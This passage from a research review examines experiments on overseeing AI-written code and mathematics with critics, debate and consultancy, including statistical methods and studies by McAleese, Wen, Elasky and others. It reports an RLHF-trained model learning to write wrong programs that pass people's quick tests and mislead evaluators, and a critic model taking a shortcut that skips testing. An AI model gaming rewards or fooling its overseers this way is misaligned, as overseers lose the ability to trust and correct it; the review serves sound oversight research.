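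Checking by hand the cases where the judge and the key disagree can settle this. In the third row, reviewers would examine the programs that the assisted judge rejected but the key passed. They would find real bugs in the 20 programs that made a positive uplift look negative, and relabeling those programs would bring the measured uplift to plus two.

Auditing only the assisted judge's disagreements with the key would bias the result, though. In the last row, the critic persuades the judge to accept 30 more bad programs, all of which pass the tests. These count as agreements with the key, so the reviewers would never see them. The reviewers should instead check every program whose verdict changed between the two conditions, in either direction. Programs with the same verdict in both conditions add nothing to the uplift under any key, so this usually takes far less work than checking the whole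 set. If too many verdicts changed, the reviewers can check a random sample of them. As in the other audits, they should work blind.

False fails can cause the same problem. One task that Elasky and colleagues found in BigCodeBench requires the program to read a constant named `DATA`, but the test file never defines it. In their debate, one model followed the description and the other defined the constant inside its function as a precaution, and both programs failed the tests. If the arguments convinced a judge that a program met the description, accepting it would count as a false acceptance under the key.

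The researchers argue that errors in the answer key distort debate more than consultancy. A critic gains by pointing out that a program will fail the tests, even when the tests are at fault.

### Pairing, clustering and sample size

An experiment is more precise if judges evaluate the same programs with and without assistance. Some programs are hard for everyone to judge, and comparing the assisted and unassisted verdicts on each program removes that difference in difficulty from the result.

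Suppose judges evaluate 400 programs in each condition, with an accuracy of 70% alone and 76% with a critic. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as unrelated, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points. Now suppose we know that 44 programs were judged correctly only with the critic and 20 only without it. For a paired comparison, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{c + d - \frac{(c-d)^2}{n}}$$

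where $c$ and $d$ are those two counts and $n$ is the number of programs. It comes to two points, and the interval narrows to 2.1–9.9. This is the paired formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied to verdicts that are either right or wrong.

A person who has already judged a program will remember it, so different people have to judge it with and without assistance. Each person should judge some programs in each condition, in random order. Otherwise the assisted group might contain better programmers.

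Verdicts also come in clusters. Judges tend to misjudge programs together when they answer the same confusing problem, and one careless judge affects every program in a batch. With 100 problems, ten programs for each and a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same problem, 1,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

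The correction adds up the deviations within each problem before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \left(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change in the judge's score on program $i$ (1, 0 or −1), $\bar{d}$ is the average change, and $g$ indexes the problems.

The experimenter also has to allow for clustering by judge. With ten judges, collecting more verdicts from each gives little information about how other judges would perform. A mixed-effects model can estimate the variation between problems and between judges together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that a simple version of this model assumes the same amount of variation for all groups, which may not fit if some problems are much more repetitive than others.

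Such corrections are often missing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own comparison, which treated several attempts at the same question as independent and so made their estimate of the probability that debate was best too confident.

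Macro-F1 and the MCC are not averages over programs, so these formulas don't apply to them directly. Elasky and colleagues used a bootstrap instead. They resampled the tasks with replacement 10,000 times, recalculated the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy each time, and took the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If there are several programs per problem, the experimenter should resample whole problems.

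The required number of programs depends on the smallest uplift worth detecting. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of size $\delta$, it is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the per-program differences. If assistance changes whether the verdict is right on 16% of programs, as in the example, detecting six points takes about 340 programs and detecting three takes about 1,390. Clustering raises both numbers. An imperfect key does too, because it shrinks the effect to be detected. Measuring eight points when the truth is ten raises the requirement by roughly 56%.

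When the judge is a model, the experimenter can also average several verdicts on each program. In an example by Miller, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds of it. After a few repeats, adding new problems helps more than collecting further verdicts on the same ones.

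A small experiment that finds no uplift may have missed a useful one. For the two model pairings where debate had no clear effect, Elasky and colleagues calculate that they could reliably have detected only differences of at least 3.3 and 4.6 points in macro-F1. They therefore rule out only gains larger than these.

### Baselines with equal time or compute

A judge who spends 20 minutes with a critic may do better than one who spends ten minutes alone just because of the extra time, so the unassisted judge should get the same total time. A generic checklist is also worth testing in place of the critique, since a reminder to try empty lists and repeated values might help nearly as much as a critic that has read the program.

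For model judges, the equivalent is to match computation. In the main programming comparison by Elasky and colleagues, debate used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task and consultancy used 38,000. To see whether the extra computation explained debate's advantage, the researchers tried two independent consultants, each defending its own answer. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and with a pairing of smaller models it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Extra computation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the programming result, though the researchers didn't test every way of using it. Another good baseline would be the majority of several verdicts from the unassisted judge.

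A poorly instructed judge also makes a weak baseline. With the same models, simplifying the judge's instructions cut debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3, mainly because the consultancy score rose. Experimenters who spend weeks improving the critic's instructions should put comparable effort into the unassisted judge's instructions.

### The agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing forms of oversight. They imagine a judge who always accepts the answer an AI agent chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything, and would still believe the agent if it started lying.

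Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an agent does by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the same question twice, telling the agent to argue for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in the other. If $q_T$ is the probability the judge gives the right answer in the first run, and $q_F$ the probability the judge gives the wrong answer in the second, then

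$$\text{agent score difference} = \log q_T - \log q_F$$

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the judge is. To measure this difference with code, the agent would argue once for a program that passes the unit tests and once for a program that fails them on the same task.

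The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs, except in simultaneous debate between copies of one model. There the judge hears both sides whichever answer the agent defends, so one transcript serves for both runs and the agent score difference depends only on the judge's confidence in the right answer. In consultancy the runs differ, and accuracy depends on how often the consultant argues for the truth, which the agent score difference avoids having to assume.

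Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced logarithms with a squared-error score, which stays finite when a probability is zero and has a maximum of 2. The judge scored 1.37–1.42 with debate, 1.24 with no arguments, and 0.28–0.37 with consultancy. Questioning a consultant apparently made this judge easier to mislead. The experiment was small and the models are now old, so the numbers are mainly an illustration.

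The measure is reliable only if the agent argues for a wrong answer as well as a real deceiver would. In the NYU pilots, models often refused to do this or did it badly. Weak arguments for wrong answers lower $q_F$ and make the oversight look better than it is. An average can also hide rare disasters, so the researchers suggest examining the worst cases separately.

The measure still requires a sound answer key, because the experimenter has to know which answer is true. If the key swaps the two answers, $q_T$ and $q_F$ change places and the question counts with the opposite sign. Oversight that rewards honesty on that question would then appear to reward lying.

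## What experiments with human judges have found

Only a few experiments have asked people to judge AI-written code or mathematics and compared their verdicts with an answer key. The best-known study of help for human reviewers, the 2024 CriticGPT work by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, mainly scored the reviews that people and models wrote. It checked people's verdicts against a test suite only in a short appendix. The AI critic helped reviewers in the main experiments but not in the appendix.

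### CriticGPT

CriticGPT was a model from the GPT-4 family. It read a request and ChatGPT's code, quoted passages from the code, and described a possible fault in each.

To produce training material, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. They were also supposed to run a critic on the altered program three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The researchers updated the contractors' critic twice over several months, so contractors had to write many of the bugs to evade an early version of CriticGPT.

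The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and then CriticGPT, as in ordinary RLHF. When reviewing a program, the finished system generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

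Raising $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

In the evaluation, contractors compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written each one. They had a description of the known bug and rated whether each critique mentioned it, missed any other serious problem, included a nitpick or invented a bug. The same pool of contractors wrote the human critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals.

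CriticGPT caught the most inserted bugs, followed by ordinary ChatGPT, and both caught many more than the contractors did. For these bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, which an earlier reviewer had already noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. (The 95% confidence interval for this figure is about 58–67%, widened from the 69% interval in the paper.) McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

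The models also raised many more false alarms than people did, although CriticGPT raised fewer than ChatGPT. For example, CriticGPT caught the security flaw in the `/safedir` function, but it also flagged opening the file in read-only mode as a problem because some uses need write access, which the task did not require.

The researchers also tested human-machine teams, in which a contractor began with CriticGPT's comments already in the review form. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. The teams' reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and raters preferred them 60% of the time. The teams' reviews contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than unaided contractors' reviews. The teams were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone, so the contractors seem to have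 contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

This is good evidence that a critic helps people find bugs that exist, but much weaker evidence that it helps them decide whether a program has a bug. Every program in these evaluations had a known bug, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they assume catching more problems leads to better judgments.

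### The same contractors with an answer key

The appendix experiment tested this assumption. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to difficult competition problems, ran the test suites, and paired a passing program with a failing one. Contractors from the same pool had 20 minutes to decide which program was correct, with or without a critique of each. The critiques produced a small gain that was not statistically significant.

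| | Main experiments | Appendix experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | ChatGPT's code with a known bug | One passing and one failing program for the same problem |
| Contractor's task | Write a review | Pick the passing program |
| Time | Median of about 50 minutes | Limit of 20 minutes |
| Running the code | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Critic | CriticGPT, choosing among 28 candidates | Early GPT-4-sized critic, one critique per program |
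| How the result was scored | Contractors rated the critiques | Test suite determined the right choice |
| Effect of the critic | More comprehensive reviews | No significant gain in accuracy |

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation compared with the author model. They had to sample the author model many times to find problems on which people struggled to tell the two programs apart, but the critic had only one attempt at finding a mistake in each program, and it usually failed. They did not study whether much more computation would have helped the critic.

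False alarms may be another reason. Suppose a contractor can't follow either program and relies entirely on the critic, choosing the program without a reported serious bug and guessing if the critic reports one in both or neither. If the critic reports a bug in the failing program with probability $h$ and in the passing program with probability $a$, independently, the contractor is right with probability

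$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{h - a}{2}$$

A critic that objects to 70% of failing programs and 60% of passing ones would raise accuracy only from 50% to 55%. The main experiments used no bug-free programs, so they could not measure $a$, and a critic with these rates could have done very well in them.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The appendix result is also weak evidence against critics in general, because it concerns single critiques by an early model. Contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder, which McAleese and colleagues took as a sign that a better critic could help. Repeating the experiment with a current critic would be inexpensive and more informative than another comparison of critiques.

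### When wrong programs pass the judge's own tests

Wen and colleagues had ten students judge solutions to 250 APPS problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter coding model either before or after RLHF. The students received no assistance, but they could run code and had ten minutes per program. They did not know which version of the model had written a program, and none of them saw the same problem twice. A program counted as correct if it passed the whole test suite, whereas training had rewarded passing only the two easiest tests.

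After the model was trained with RLHF, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The students put slightly more effort into the later programs, spending 558 seconds on average, up from 540, and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators tried, even though it passed just 27% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions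 and more complicated branching, which made their mistakes harder to find by reading.

Training on two easy tests therefore seems to have taught the model to pass the kind of test people write in a hurry. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the whole suite, its wrong programs misled people far less often, which supports this explanation.

With only ten judges, the statistical evidence is modest. Nine of the ten made more errors after RLHF, and the p-value for the average increase was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

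The students' stated confidence deserves little weight because of how the researchers paid them. Students who claimed to be certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, while those who chose "unsure" earned $2. A student who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers and that the confidence levels are not true probabilities.

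The paper's formulas also contain a mistake. They define the human error rate as the share of cases where $R^* \neq R^{\text{train}}$, and a false acceptance as a case where $R^* = 0$ and $R^{\text{train}} = 1$. Here $R^*$ is true correctness and $R^{\text{train}}$ is the training reward. The surrounding text describes human ratings, so both formulas should have $R^{\text{human}}$ in place of $R^{\text{train}}$. As printed, the second formula would count wrong programs that pass the two easiest tests, regardless of how people judged them.

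### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this experiment represents ordinary RLHF. Their failed replication concerns the paper's other task, answering questions about long stories. The original code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the model could read about 4,000, and the reward model received no part of the story. The author model usually couldn't work out the answer. In their runs of the original code, it learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

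They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer author model and had it reason step by step. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. As a control, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The truncation therefore mattered a great deal, but it can't fully explain the original result.

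In the programming task, they found a milder version of the same fault. A 384-token limit cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, so the model may have lacked information it needed. They did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, and they write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on code.

The original researchers reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

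The reply is only partly convincing, because the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention either choice. The paper supports the narrower claim that RLHF with severely limited information can produce misleading answers.

Why the model came to write such programs matters less for an oversight experiment, though, because the students did judge them and the test suite showed which were wrong. The students could run code, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also measured the model's accuracy before RLHF at about 35%. RLHF barely changed that accuracy, so a judge who rejected every program afterward would have been wrong roughly 35% of the time, less often than the students.

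### Breaking programs into pieces

Reorganizing tangled programs might make them easier to judge. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model split each program into smaller functions, each with a description of its subtask. They checked that the reorganized program gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so it kept the original's mistakes.

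To find out which decompositions help, the researchers timed people as they repaired programs. They defined the assistive value of a decomposed program $A_d$ as

$$\eta(A_d) = \int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\, dt$$

where $\text{eval}(A_d^t)$ is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time $t$. Suppose a program passes 40% of the tests for the first ten minutes and all of them for the next 20. Its assistive value over half an hour is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24, out of a possible 30. A faster repair would give a higher value.

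GPT-4 then received a few pairs of decompositions, with one more helpful than the other in each pair, and people's comments on them. Using these examples, it critiqued a first attempt at decomposing a new program, wrote improved versions and picked the one it predicted would help most.

The main experiment used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The participants were 11 expert programmers and 19 less skilled programmers. Six of the experts had won medals in national or international olympiads.

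| Programs fully repaired | Original program | Decomposed program |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts with decomposed programs did about as well as experts without them. They also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Nearly all the benefit came on problems that took unassisted non-experts more than 40 minutes. (The timing is not entirely clear. The instructions let people stop after 30 minutes, but the paper describes repairs that took more than an hour.)

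These effects are large, but they concern repairing programs rather than judging them. Every program was wrong to begin with, so nobody had to decide whether to accept it. Participants could also submit their changes as they worked and stopped once the program passed all the hidden tests. A judge in an oversight experiment has no such signal, and recognizing that a program is correct may be the hardest part of the job. The researchers also note that they did not test decomposition on the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook.

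When people compared two decompositions without repairing the programs, they correctly guessed which would help more 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples of earlier repairs, was right 78.1% of the time. A simple rule that turned every loop and `if` statement into its own function produced the least complex code by standard measures, but did not effectively help people. Experimenters therefore have to measure what people achieve with an aid, rather than rely on judges' first impressions or measures of code complexity.

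### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Few studies from the past two years have scored people's judgments of code or mathematics against an answer key, and the main ones used output from models that are now far behind the best.

The closest recent study on code tested whether explanations help. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written about its output. Participants assumed the function was correct and judged whether the assertion was correct, meaning that no valid input and output would make it fail.

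Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. The most extreme example involved a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the incorrect assertion keeps the repeat from the first list and gives the expected result as 1, 1. Only 10% of participants recognized this assertion as incorrect, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

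Some participants also saw a comment explaining in plain English what the assertion checked. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even exact ones brought no significant gain over no comment. Participants who saw comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were less accurate than those with exact comments and more confident than those with no comment.

These comments described the assertion without saying whether it was right, so the result applies to explanations, not critiques. Participants took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud as they worked, often used an example that would make the assertion fail, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. A critic that supplied such an example could help people catch incorrect assertions that look right at first.

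*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested critiques and critiques of critiques in mathematics. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most were experienced data annotators. In one experiment, they answered hard multiple-choice questions from China's college entrance exam with increasing amounts of help from a model.

| What the participant saw | Accuracy with help from Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy with help from Qwen2.5-72B |
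|---|---|---|
| The question only | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Also two answers by the model | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Also two critiques of those answers | 56.3% | 70.3% |
| Also two critiques of those critiques | 54.7% | 65.6% |

The researchers conclude that recursive critiques enable effective oversight, because people usually did better than the model had at the previous stage. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger one. If this task had 64 questions, like the study's others, those gains equal two questions and one question. The next layer of critiques lowered accuracy with both models. The results are too imprecise to show whether critiques helped.

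Critiques by people looked more useful. In a separate experiment with easier mathematics questions, participants were right 82.5% of the time when they saw two other people's answers, and 90.6% of the time when they also saw two human critiques. A majority vote among people who had seen only the answers was right 86.6% of the time with about the same total effort, so roughly half of the gain may have come from the extra effort.

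The most careful recent study, *Confirmation bias*, asked people to choose between two answers to questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The questions have known answers, though none involve code or mathematics. They were chosen so that the model's initial answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

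In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Half first read model-written arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be repeated.

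In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time, about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also received its suggestions for checking them. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the experiment tested fairly weak assistance.

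Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken this as support for its conclusion. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. A group of ten is too small to prove much, but the result is a good reason to include an unassisted condition and to let some judges form an opinion before they see the model's answer.

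The same paper re-examines the early sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy in which participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone detecting the model's mistakes, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the judge can.

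Some studies have also tested debate with human judges, though fewer have used tasks of this kind. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used mystery stories, and judges' accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another, so a result based on a few stories could easily change with the choice of stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion about people than about weak models, so results from model judges may not hold for human ones.

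## What experiments with model judges have found

In most recent oversight experiments, the judge is a language model weaker than the one that wrote the answer. Human judges would be too slow and expensive. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about five million model calls. Training with a judge requires at least one verdict for every attempt by the author model.

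Substituting a weak model for a human judge assumes that the model, when judging a stronger one, will overlook similar mistakes and fall for similar arguments as a person would when judging an AI that outperforms them. This is doubtful, partly because many of the pairings below use models from the same family, which probably share blind spots. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study of debate training that human oversight of superhuman AI may fail in qualitatively different ways.

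The assumption matters less if developers use models as judges anyway. A company could have its previous model judge the next one during training, and an experiment with a weak model judge would then be a small-scale version of that arrangement.

### Debate compared with no help at all

In the 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about nine sets of questions before four judges. Only one set, GSM8KQA, combined mathematics with code. To build it, the researchers had a model write 32 short Python programs for each grade-school word problem and ran them all. They then paired a program whose output matched the stored answer with one whose output did not, and the judge had to pick the correct program.

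Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline. A harder test compares debate with the judge answering alone. For this, they pooled the five text-only sets on which the judge had the same information as the debaters, including GSM8KQA. Debate made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It made GPT-3.5 more accurate (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate with debate, though it was the same model as the debaters. One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps.

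The results looked a little better when the arguing model defended the answer it believed. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often if a second model argued against it. But they also rejected more correct answers, so overall accuracy on these sets was about the same as in consultancy, where one model argues unopposed.

The researchers also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their best judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

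### Eleven losses in sixteen conditions

In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let all the models choose their own positions and allowed judges to accept both solutions or neither. They compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, combining two task sets, two model families, one or two solutions per task, and speeches either used as generated or selected as the best of four. Verdicts were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one.

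Debate's win over consultancy came on the ARC-AGI puzzles with GPT-5-mini, a single solution and selected speeches. Judges were right 80.1% of the time with debate and 75.0% with consultancy. Without the selection, the figures were 72.6% with debate and 78.0% with consultancy.

In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the proposed answers did at least as well as judges who also read speeches. When there were two solutions, adding consultancy speeches changed only 4.6% of the verdicts. Adding a debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. Even if all the other changes were improvements, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points.

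Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two wrong but confident debaters, each answering the other's objections, give a judge the impression that one of them must be right. On the programming tasks, some of the damage probably came from faulty tests and descriptions in the answer key. Such faults can't explain the puzzle results, because a puzzle answer either matches the stored grid or doesn't.

### Three gains in five pairings

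In the May follow-up, Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and harder tasks, with code problems from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One model wrote a solution, and a second copy of the model, acting as critic, read it and decided whether to agree.

| Task | Author model and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
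|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |

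Debate helped in three pairings, only one of them on code. The gain on code depended on the judge's instructions and fell to 7.3 points under simpler ones. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the author model's defense and to work through an example independently. The researchers read a sample of debates in which the judge had overruled two debaters who were both right, and found that the judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so those gains may be too large too.

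In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. Reducing false acceptances is more valuable than reducing false rejections if the verdicts are used as rewards.

The debate researcher Julian Michael objected that macro-F1 might favor debate, because it rewards judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts a random half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40, though neither can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points in the successful code pairing and by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

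Their June update added three pairings on competition mathematics, scored by final answers. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight pairings. "Answer and critique" means the judge saw the solution and the critic's opening statement but none of the later exchanges.

| Task | Judge | Answer only | Answer and critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
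| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

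The last two columns show why the researchers count five successes out of eight, including gpt-oss on mathematics. The gpt-oss judge did just as well on mathematics when it saw only the answer (0.750) as it did after a full debate (0.746). Debate beat consultancy there because consultancy had made the judge worse. A developer deciding whether to use a critic should compare debate with the answer alone, and debate improved on the answer alone in four pairings.

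Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings of the May study. Judges who read the whole debate gave the same verdict as judges who stopped at the critic's opening statement in 94–99% of cases. The 2024 study also found that three rounds of argument worked no better than one. A single critique therefore seems to provide nearly all the benefit with less computation, at least with models not trained to debate.

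### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and when the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarizing it.

An account of the study by Elasky and colleagues includes an example of each outcome. In the successful example, the task was to build a tree (a branching network with a root) of *n* points so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other point connects directly to the root. The program checked for a lower minimum, so it accepted impossible requests. Without the critic, the judge tried the task's examples, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic then supplied the correct minimum and a failing case. The judge rederived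 the minimum, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

In the other example, a program worked for every positive *n* but wrongly printed 4 for *n* = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge produced a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

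To see how common this was, the researchers checked transcripts for whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. Judges in the three successful pairings had done so for at least 88% of their correct verdicts under consultancy and at least 91% under debate. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%.

The pattern fits the proposed condition, but five pairings are too few to establish it. A measure unrelated to debate's success would rank the three successful pairings above the other two 10% of the time by chance, and the researchers considered several measures. Both parts of the condition held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so these results can't show which part matters. The rates here cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges checked the critic before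 reaching a wrong one.

The first part of the condition may also follow almost from arithmetic alone. In the successful pairings, judges that saw a critique scored within three points of the critic. If a judge simply adopts the critic's opinion, its score will rise by roughly the critic's original lead.

Other evidence suggests that this is much of what happened. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model on code raised the score with consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805, but the score with debate stayed at about 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank to 3.3 points. In the June update, Elasky and colleagues write that the judge is probably just rubber-stamping the critic. On code, the 35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, which explains some of the difference.

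If the judge only copies the critic's verdict, a developer could save money by using that verdict directly. A separate judge is worth having only if it sometimes catches a mistaken or dishonest critic, and an experiment with honest critics hardly tests this.

For code, a critic can make its objection easier to check by supplying an input on which the program fails. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it took a shortcut and largely stopped running tests, since 85% of the training programs were wrong. Its accuracy on other programs stayed between 56% and 58%. They then gave most of the reward for a correct rejection only if the model produced a valid input that broke the program. Its accuracy on a new benchmark rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4%. The training required official tests and reference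 solutions, but a judge can confirm the finished model's objections by running the program on the inputs it supplies.

### Training the author model against a judge

None of these experiments trained the author model. Google DeepMind's August 2026 study did, which matters because a model can learn during training what fools the judge.

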